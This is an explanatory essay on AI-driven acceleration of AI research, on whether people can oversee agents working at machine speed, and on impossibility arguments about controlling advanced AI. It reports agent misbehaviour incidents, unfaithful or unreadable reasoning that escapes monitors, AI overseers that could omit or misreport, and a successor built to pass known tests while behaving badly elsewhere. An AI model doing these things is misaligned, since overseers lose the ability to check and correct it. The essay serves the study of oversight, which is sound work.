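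In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set this goal itself and used its own measurements to judge that it had succeeded. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, and researchers handed hardly any high-level planning over to the agents. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

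Agents do best when a program can score the result. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up, as much as possible, code that trains a small AI model. The code must still pass the same checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These results are useful for comparing models, but the size of the speedup depends on how slow the original code was. Real training code has less waste, which helps explain why AlphaEvolve gained only 1%.

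### Choosing what to try

Anthropic also tested models' research judgement. In records of its researchers' work with Claude, it found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It chose the model's idea 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

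These were moments when the person was known to have chosen badly, so even a mediocre adviser might often have done better. Anthropic therefore ran the same test on 127 moments when the person had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time. Taken at face value, the two results mean that a model would beat the researchers overall only if the researchers chose badly at more than two thirds of such moments. The 20% covers several models, so the best one may do better. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months still suggests that the models' judgement is improving.

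A harder test is to give an agent a whole research question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the answers could not be online or in the training data. One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken into separate traits and controlled by adjusting the network's numbers. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits and additional computing power for experiments.

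The researchers who had spent months on the same questions for their own papers graded the agents' two papers on a conference scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of the eleven colleagues whom Kirgis and Kapoor had asked for predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable, and resembled the graders' own early ideas.

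The agents struggled when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other gave up on six approaches within fourteen hours, often after small and unconvincing tests, and then spent the rest of its time arguing that no such alarm was possible. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They finished with more than half of their model credits unused. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same way, although it used up its credits in just over two days.

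Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A software fault wiped part of the agents' working memory several times. None of this seems likely to have turned good papers into bad ones, but the result may already be out of date. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research, and both companies have since released stronger models.

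*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop standard but below main conference standard, and rated their novelty low. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of such tests, cites two experiments on research ideas. Judges rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, but when experts carried out both sets of ideas, the advantage disappeared and reviewers rated the human projects higher.

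Anthropic responds to this kind of evidence by arguing that breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between, it says, comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents are good at. If so, a system that cannot write an original paper could still do most of the work on a better model. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much AI development depends on open-ended research. Conferences reward novelty, but a company trying to improve its next model may not need it very often.

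### Whether the models are improving faster

One way to avoid this disagreement is to look at how quickly the models improve, regardless of how the work gets done. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look outsiders have had. Between August and October a small METR team studied Anthropic's internal test results, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

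METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests with checkable answers. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that progress since that date was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

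Faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI doing research accounted for about 80% of it, while other causes probably played a part in late 2025. But METR had no decisive evidence on this, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed. METR also found that AI had not yet carried out any major, high-impact piece of model training on its own.

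A new training method can make progress look faster for a while, whether people or AI invented it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that three of four measures of AI capability had sped up, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the scores of public models alone could reflect a single jump, with Mythos, and no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out.

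Most readers cannot check METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and disclose where it had relied on the removed material.

The dispute matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. In an August document, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. The company was less confident of this than before, Benzinga (2026) reported, because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further gains. The private version of the document was less definite, according to *Twice as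 Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold gives little warning if the company and its reviewers are still arguing months later about whether it was crossed.

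Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and it attributed one model's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment. Yet in an interview covered by The News International in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

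Kavukcuoglu may have meant only that AI helps to build its successors, which nobody disputes. Even if he meant something stronger, both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company might need more and more help from AI just to keep progress steady, and its index would show no acceleration. But the October report deserves more weight because its index is a measurement, while the interview is an executive's opinion. The report also shows that AI can write most of a company's code without making the company's models improve noticeably faster.

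### What a doubling would imply

If AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on its training compute $C$ and on the efficiency $M$ of the methods used to train it:

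$$\text{effective compute} = C \times M$$

The total growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of $C$ and $M$. If they used to contribute equally and $C$ grows no faster than before, $M$ has to grow three times as fast to double the total rate. If $M$ used to contribute two thirds, it has to grow two and a half times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up came from AI, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

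Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so progress depends on the square root of the product of labour and experimental compute. With the same compute, making progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's estimate is roughly ten times as much labour, though this is very uncertain. Informal polls of Anthropic's staff produced estimates as high as twelvefold, but METR gave them little weight because people had answered without much thought.

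The square root strongly affects this result, but there is little evidence for it because Whitfill and Wu could not determine how easily labour replaces compute. If labour replaces compute easily, a smaller gain in labour would explain the doubling, but if it can't, no amount of extra labour would have been enough.

For this reason, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees the doubling as evidence against the strongest claims that a shortage of experiments will hold research back. A shortage could still appear later. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research considerably sooner, but is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow.

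### How long until AI does all of it

Researchers were worried about automated AI research before most of these measurements existed. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named it among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, who had seen more of the relevant evidence but also had more reason to believe their own work was important.

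Forecasts from 2026 still differ widely. Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that AI research will involve no people by the end of 2028. In a November debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Clark and Erdil are forecasting different events, since AI research could stop needing people without causing an intelligence explosion if a shortage of compute held it back. Cotra writes that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation relies on about a year of uncertain data from one company, and Ord showed that data from a limited period cannot establish the shape of the curve.

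Faster coding can leave people in charge of the pace for a long time. Suppose AI makes a share $s$ of research work $m$ times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. The work as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/m}$$

The parts of a job that don't get faster limit how much the whole job can speed up, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the researcher gets about 1.8 times as much done, and even instant coding would only double the total. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it.

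In a closed loop, AI does all of the research. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, the remaining 10% would limit the speed-up to tenfold. At 99% the limit would be a hundredfold, and at 100% only compute and the length of experiments would set the pace. Most of the possible acceleration therefore comes from automating the last few per cent of the work, and a company that had automated 90% of its research could still seem, from its rate of progress, far from a takeoff. In 2026 people mostly still choose the problems, judge the results and review the code. This work is also how they keep control of the process, but a company in a hurry has a strong reason to hand it over to AI.

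The measurements make long estimates of the time until takeoff less safe to rely on, though they don't give a date for it. Suppose the remaining work would take four years at the pace of early 2025. At twice that pace, it would take two years. If the pace doubled again after the first year, it would take eighteen months, and safety researchers who had planned on four years would have less than half that time.

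## Whether people can oversee research done at machine speed

To oversee AI research, people have to find out what the systems are doing, and once most of the researchers are AI agents, there may be far too much to read. Lermen has quantified this claim, called the oversight premise.

### A trillion tokens a day

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Lermen imagines 10,000 agents, each writing 1,000 tokens a second around the clock. A day has 86,400 seconds, so together they write

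$$10^4 \times 10^3 \times 86{,}400 \approx 8.6 \times 10^{11} \text{ tokens a day}$$

or roughly a trillion. Lermen compares them with 1,000 people who do nothing but read, at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week. Averaged over seven days, they get through

$$\frac{10^3 \times 250 \times 60 \times 40}{7} \approx 8.6 \times 10^7 \text{ words a day}$$

If a word counts as one token, the agents write 10,000 times as much as the people can read. Lermen expects the gap to grow, because the world's AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022. If the number of agents grows at that rate, the ratio will pass a million to one within four years, even if the agents never become more efficient.

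Some of these inputs favor the argument, but changing them barely affects the conclusion. English text has about four tokens for every three words, which lowers the ratio to about 7,500. The writing speed comes from a result that Nvidia announced in 2025 as breaking a barrier, so many agents may be slower. But a tenth as many agents at a tenth of the speed would still write 100 times as much as the readers could read. The reading speed of 250 words a minute is also for ordinary reading, and checking code or a chain of reasoning takes much longer.

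The most important assumption is that overseers have to read everything, but no laboratory director reads every note and draft the staff produce. The same figures also look less hopeless per agent. The 1,000 readers could read about 8,600 words a day on each of the 10,000 agents, the length of a long research paper. After four years of growth at Lermen's rate, they could read 74 words a day on each, or about three sentences.

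### Trusting the summary

People could not write those daily reports without first reading the agents' work, so other AI systems would have to write them. Lermen cites a similar Google DeepMind proposal, in which AI monitors that are cheap to run pass uncertain cases to more capable ones. Most of what people knew about the research would then come from AI systems. A summary ten thousand times shorter than the original can easily omit what matters most, through carelessness or dishonesty.

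Lermen points out that a reliable, aligned AI overseer is a goal of alignment research, so a plan that depends on one assumes part of the solution. Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it had the same flaw.

Developers can reduce this dependence by using an older model, which people have studied for longer, as the overseer and having people compare some of its summaries with the full record. This works as long as the older model can follow what the newer ones are doing, which is likely to get harder with each generation.

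At Anthropic, an AI reviewer already reads every proposed code change. When the company tested it on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer is clearly useful, but it would still have missed about two thirds of them.

Oversight of AI agents already fails at times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI had listed 19 cases of agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, most of which it did not discover or disclose until months after they happened.

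### Why people stop checking

People check a machine less carefully once it has been right for a while. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a 1999 flight-simulator experiment in which Skitka and colleagues gave some participants an automatic warning system. Those participants missed 41% of the problems the system failed to flag, while participants without the system missed 3%.

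Something similar may be happening in code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code for public software projects over seven months. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the code in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over that time, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

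But the AI-written code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a later study of the same data, confirmed the rise in approvals but found no significant decline in how specific or constructive the reviewers' comments were. The reviewers may have become complacent or had good reason to trust the agents more.

A test that Anthropic published in August 2026 avoids this ambiguity because the right answer was known in advance. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* reports that 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code, a coding agent that asked their permission before it ran commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after more than 50 requests. An automatic AI check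 stopped 89% of the same commands.

People added almost nothing to the AI check. *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that they stopped only six commands that the AI check would have let through. Adding human review to the AI check would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped from 89% to just under 90%.

Anthropic had a reason to publicise this result, which appeared in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, its announcement that the AI check would replace most permission requests. The testers also worked in an artificial setting and had nothing of their own to lose. Real users might be more careful, but they would have to be several times more careful to match the AI check.

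People seem to pay more attention when they are asked to approve fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to take a single step, but they reject 39% of plans for a whole task. Many of those rejections probably come from users who just want something different, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch danger, but it does suggest that they read the plans. dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study, which found that experienced users approve fewer steps individually but interrupt the agent more often, so they may be supervising differently rather than less.

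### Reasoning that people can read

Reasoning models currently write out their intermediate steps in text called the chain of thought. People or monitoring software can read it for signs of trouble that would not be visible in the finished work. Korbak and colleagues, a group from most of the major AI companies, argued in 2025 that this was a real but fragile opportunity for safety, which overseers could lose.

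Lermen gives two reasons to doubt that it will last. The first is that the text is not always a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, and it tends to be less faithful in larger and more capable models.

The second is that future models may not reason in words. To write a token, a current model reduces a long list of internal numbers to a single choice from its vocabulary, then continues from that choice. Researchers have trained experimental models to pass the numbers directly to the next step instead. This can preserve more information, but it leaves no text for anyone to read. An AI asked to make its successor more efficient might choose such a design without intending to hide anything.

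Developers could refuse to use such designs. How far that would set them back depends on how much better unreadable reasoning turns out to be. A company can easily do without a 5% gain in efficiency, but if unreadable reasoning makes models ten times as efficient, a company that insists on readable reasoning will fall behind its rivals.

### Checking a sample

Overseers of AI research can check a sample of the work, just as tax inspectors estimate how common cheating is without auditing every taxpayer. If the agents' output of roughly a trillion tokens a day consisted of work sessions of 100,000 tokens each, there would be about 8.6 million sessions a day, and Lermen's 1,000 readers could read about 860 of them in full. If one session in a hundred contained a serious fault that the readers could recognise, they would find about eight or nine a day.

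This result depends on how common the fault is and how many sessions people read, but not on how many sessions there are. If the agents wrote a hundred times as much, the readers would still find eight or nine instances of the fault a day. For common faults, the growing gap between how much agents write and how much people read does not matter much.

Rare faults would take longer to find. If one session in 10,000 contained a fault, the readers would find a faulty session about every twelve days, and by then the agents would have produced about 10,000 of them. A fault that happened only once would have a one in 10,000 chance of being in that day's sample.

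Sampling is therefore good at finding a model's habits. This is useful because training shapes a model's general tendencies, and a developer who discovers a bad habit can retrain the model. Sampling also covers real work, which is an advantage over tests because models can often recognise a test. But if a single act could do irreversible harm, as the fourth premise of the argument implies, a random sample would almost certainly miss it. Overseers would have to decide in advance which kinds of work are critical, such as changes to the code that trains the next model, and check all work of those kinds.

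### Proofs that a computer can check

For some work, people can avoid most of the reading. In formal verification, a programmer states exactly what a program must do and then proves mathematically that it always does so. A small program called a proof checker checks every step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. People therefore have to trust the checker but not the model.

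In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company and its partner Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this work took a few weeks.

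Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. At ten words a line, one of Lermen's full-time readers would need almost 58 years to read them. With a proof checker, people need to read only the statement of what Claude proved and the description of the computer it assumed.

Those statements are narrow. EconoTimes explains that the proofs cover 239 points where test programs call the libraries. From each point, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. This holds for a simplified model of a computer that does one thing at a time with a fixed amount of memory. The libraries could still have other bugs, including ones that produce wrong answers without a crash.

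Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. As proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the point is sound.

In mathematics, it can be easy for people to understand what a machine has proved, even when the proof is very long. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines to prove that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. People can learn what those lines establish by reading the theorem's statement, which is a single sentence.

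AI research falls somewhere in between. Agents could prove that a faster version of a program gives the same results as the old one, or that the software restricting their access to other computers has no memory errors. This would help oversight because people could stop reading a great deal of code. But nobody knows how to write "the next model will be honest" as a precise statement about the billions of numbers in a network. Proofs can therefore reduce the reading less for the questions that worry overseers most than for ordinary engineering.

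### Making research wait for approval

Developers could also limit the agents to a pace people can follow. The agents would stop at set points, such as before a large training run or before a new model gets access to the company's systems, and continue only when people had approved the next step. People can require these stops however fast the agents write, so the volume of output alone cannot put the process beyond human control.

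The cost follows from Amdahl's law, with human review as the part that doesn't get faster. Suppose a round of research takes 100 days when people do everything: 90 days of work and 10 days of review. If AI does the work 30 times as fast, it takes 3 days, and the whole round takes 13. The research is then 7.7 times as fast as before, and review takes up more than three quarters of the time. The table shows how many days a round takes with different amounts of review:

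| Who does the work | 10 days of review | 1 day of review | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 91 | 90 |
| AI, 30 times as fast | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| AI, 300 times as fast | 10.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

When people do the work, cutting review from ten days to one makes a company about 10% faster. If AI does the work 30 times as fast as people, the same cut makes the company more than three times as fast, and if AI is 300 times as fast, almost eight times. The review is the same in all three cases, but companies are more tempted to drop it as AI improves.

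Code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company expects that if AI eventually builds its own successors, people will move most of their effort to oversight and checking, which would then slow everything else down.

Developers can reduce the time lost to human review. Agents can start on the next round while people review the last one, and throw away the new work if the reviewers find a fault. This avoids most of the waiting, but because the agents are building on unchecked work, it is safe only for steps that people can reverse. Developers can also concentrate review on a few important decisions, such as whether to start a large training run. A company's supply of chips limits the number of these runs, even if it has 10,000 agents writing a trillion tokens a day. If each run occupied the main data centre for a month, reviewers would have only twelve a year to approve, and could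 spend weeks on each.

Even then, approval is useful only to the extent that reviewers understand what they are approving. A training run may depend on thousands of smaller choices that agents made about code and data, and reviewers who cannot follow those choices would delay the run without checking it. To make an informed decision, they would need the samples, proofs and AI summaries, and enough time to use them.

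Competition makes that time hard to protect. In the example with AI 30 times as fast, a company that kept its ten days of review would complete 28 rounds in a year, while a rival without review would complete more than 120. Anthropic acknowledges that without a way to coordinate worldwide, companies will have to make difficult decisions about safety under competitive pressure. Sometimes people give up oversight just because it is inconvenient, even without a rival. According to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, before Anthropic changed the default, users had turned off permission requests from the start in a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions.

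## Whether mathematics rules out control

Some researchers claim that mathematics proves nobody could control a sufficiently advanced AI, however much time and care they took. This is a stronger claim than saying that companies will drop human review to save time, because a company could bring the review back. The best-known version of the argument starts from a result Alan Turing published in 1936.

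### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. It is easy to see that a program that only counts to ten will finish. It is harder to tell with a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Knowing whether it ever stops means settling Goldbach's conjecture, a problem from 1742. Running the program may not help, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day.

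Turing proved that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish. Suppose a programmer had such a procedure, called Halt. The programmer could then write a program, Contrary, that applies Halt to a copy of Contrary's own code and does the opposite of the answer. Contrary loops forever if Halt returns "finishes" and stops if Halt returns "runs forever". Halt is wrong either way, so no procedure can be right about every program. Computer scientists call a question undecidable if no single procedure can answer it correctly in every case.

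### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this result to dangerous machines. Their proof has five steps:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm, that takes any program and any input and always works out correctly whether running the program will harm people.
2. Pick any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone, but nobody needs to know whether it finishes.
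3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then carries out an instruction that harms people.
4. If T finishes, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful instruction. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets there. It therefore does harm exactly when T finishes.
5. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T finishes, and this works for every T and I. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

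This result about harm is one case of a general theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. According to the theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves that way. This applies equally to honesty and obedience, but not to features of the code, such as its length. As Alfonseca and colleagues point out, the theorem also means there can be no general test for whether a machine is superintelligent.

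Alfonseca and colleagues need two more premises to get from this theorem to the claim in their title. They assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program on any input, including programs like HaltHarm. They also define containment strictly, as a strategy that stops the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act in every other case. Such a strategy would need the procedure Harm.

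*Superintelligence cannot be contained* made a weaker claim in 2021 than in 2016. The 2016 version argued that containment is impossible in principle. The 2021 version said this only of "total containment", and added that practical methods might at best achieve "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", which would be an excellent result in safety engineering.

### One program instead of all programs

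The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge answered the paper within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) makes the main objection: developers don't need to judge every possible program, only the one they are about to run, which they can choose. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem.

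Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver to show how hard containment would be, but it also illustrates this objection. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before it stops, among all the very simple programs of a given size. No procedure can find the busy beaver for every size. In 2021 the best known program of size five wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, but nobody had proved that about 40 others would never stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases and proved that this program is the busy beaver for size five. The general problem remains undecidable, and particular cases can quickly become hopeless too. The record for size six in the 2021 paper already took more than $10^{36534}$ steps.

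Another problem with the argument is its strict definition of containment, under which a guard must never block a harmless program. A guard deciding whether to run HaltHarm could read its code, see the harmful instruction and refuse, without knowing whether T finishes. This would keep people safe, but it wouldn't count as containment because the guard would sometimes block a program that would never have done any harm. Machine-checked software proofs already work in a similar way. A checker that approves only programs with a valid proof of safety never approves a harmful one, and Rice's theorem implies only that it must also reject some harmless ones.

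CSER also argues that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. This is less convincing, because coding agents are largely meant to write and run new programs. A time limit is a better answer. Whether a program finishes within an hour is decidable, because anyone can run it in isolation for an hour to find out.

### Systems built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* and conclude that developers should build systems for which the question is decidable. They assume that a judge already exists, meaning a program that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. The question is then whether an AI always satisfies the judge.

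A neural network is a promising candidate because it computes each output with a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so it always finishes. If its input is $L$ bits long, a computer could in principle try all $2^L$ possible inputs and apply the judge to each output. In practice there are too many inputs to try, since even 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, allow about $10^{301}$ of them.

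Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to apply the judge while the system is in use. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a harmless default. This blocks every rejected output whatever the network does, and nobody has to understand the network. They also propose building larger systems from parts proven to have a given property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it.

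Agents complicate this because they work in loops, feeding each result into the next step until some condition is met, which might never happen. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They would also need a judge that evaluates the whole sequence of actions, since an agent could do harm through steps that each look acceptable.

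They acknowledge that halting makes a system's alignment decidable but doesn't make the system aligned. The same method could produce a provably misaligned system. But their argument refutes the claim that undecidability rules out safe AI, because a theorem about all programs doesn't prevent a particular system from being provably safe.

### Programs that change themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues that a proof about one system may not cover its successor. Checking one fixed, finite system is possible in principle, though it may take far too long. But no procedure can check a property across all possible finite systems, and a self-improving AI might turn into any of them.

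Gumbau Mezquita then applies Rice's theorem to upgrades. For some ways of rewriting programs, no procedure can decide for every program whether the upgrade leaves its safety unchanged. Gumbau Mezquita also claims that this holds even when people know that the present version is safe, but the paper's own example shows that this does not follow. In it, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the upgrade deletes every answer except the one to input 0. Anyone who knows that the present version is safe therefore knows that the next one won't be.

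A different example does support the claim. In it, a harmless program stores some T and I, and its upgrade turns it into HaltHarm. The upgraded version is safe only if T never finishes. So no general test can separate safe upgrades from dangerous ones, even when every program starts out safe.

This is closer to recursive self-improvement than the original theorem, but developers still don't have to accept every upgrade. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that they could allow only certain kinds of change, or stop the system after each change and check it again. These restrictions would make the system somewhat less capable or take extra time. Gumbau Mezquita adds that the result does not imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe. Löb's theorem creates a separate difficulty, because a system may be unable to prove that a successor's reasoning is trustworthy.

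The same paper includes a proof about testing. Any test examines a finite number of inputs, so a designer who knows those inputs can build a system that behaves well on them and badly elsewhere, and can keep doing so through every generation. Gumbau Mezquita does not suggest this is likely to happen by accident. It is more likely if a misaligned AI designs its successor and knows how people will test it. Unpredictable tests would help, though they could still miss rare faults.

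### Prediction, explanation and control

Yampolskiy argues more broadly that people cannot fully predict advanced AI, explain it or control it, and he treats each of these as an impossibility result.

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than people, even if they know its goals. He argues that if a person could predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

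Controlling an AI mainly requires predicting that it will not do certain things, which can be possible even when its exact actions are unpredictable. For example, an amateur cannot predict the moves of a strong chess program, but can predict that it will win and that every move will be legal, because the software allows no others. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can still be better than chance.

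His companion paper, *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), argues that advanced AIs could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations they did get. The paper's standard is complete accuracy. No engineer meets that standard when explaining a bridge, because a useful explanation leaves out most of the detail. The danger with an AI is that the explanation might leave out the details that matter, and whether it does depends on the system.

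*On Controllability of AI* (2020) brings these claims together. Yampolskiy imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop, and distinguishes four kinds of control:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
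- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and takes the passenger to a gym because exercise would be good for them.

Yampolskiy argues that literal obedience is unsafe, that delegation leaves the AI in charge, and that the options in between only trade some safety for some control. He also offers a paradox against literal obedience, in which an AI ordered to "Disobey!" cannot obey without disobeying.

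The paradox proves that no agent, human or AI, can obey every possible order. An AI that ignored the paradoxical order but shut down whenever anyone told it to would still be under control in the sense that people could correct it. The trade-off is a more serious problem, because a car that interprets its orders will sometimes interpret them wrongly. But people can remain in control without choosing every action. For example, the car that drives to the rest stop could also have an emergency brake.

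Yampolskiy supports his case with results from other fields, including a theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that a regulator which is as successful and as simple as possible must contain a model of what it regulates. He argues that people cannot model a superintelligence, so they cannot regulate one. But the theorem does not cover crude regulators such as a fuse, which protects a house by cutting the power and needs no model of the appliances in it. The comparison fails if an AI tries to get around the fuse, but the theorem does not address what an AI would want or be able to do.

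Yampolskiy is right that nobody has proved that control is possible either. His conclusion is more modest than his titles suggest, since he thinks people can make AI safer but never completely safe. He adds that partial safety is not good enough when human survival is at stake.

That last premise has some force for a system that improves itself many times. If each upgrade has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through 100 upgrades is about 37%. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves with every upgrade, the total risk stays below 2% however many upgrades there are. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky as saying that an impossibility proof would have to show that no AI could keep its cumulative chance of failure low over many rounds of self-modification. These theorems fall far short of this, because they establish only that exceptions exist among all possible programs, not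 how often the systems that developers build would fail.

### Machines that change their surroundings

The philosopher Forrest Landry does not rely on the halting problem. In *The Control Problem*, Remmelt Ellen presents an argument that he credits to Landry, which supporters call substrate-needs convergence. It has four premises:

1. Advanced machines will eventually form an ecosystem that maintains and reproduces all its own parts without people.
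2. Those parts will affect their surroundings in more ways than any built-in control system can detect and correct.
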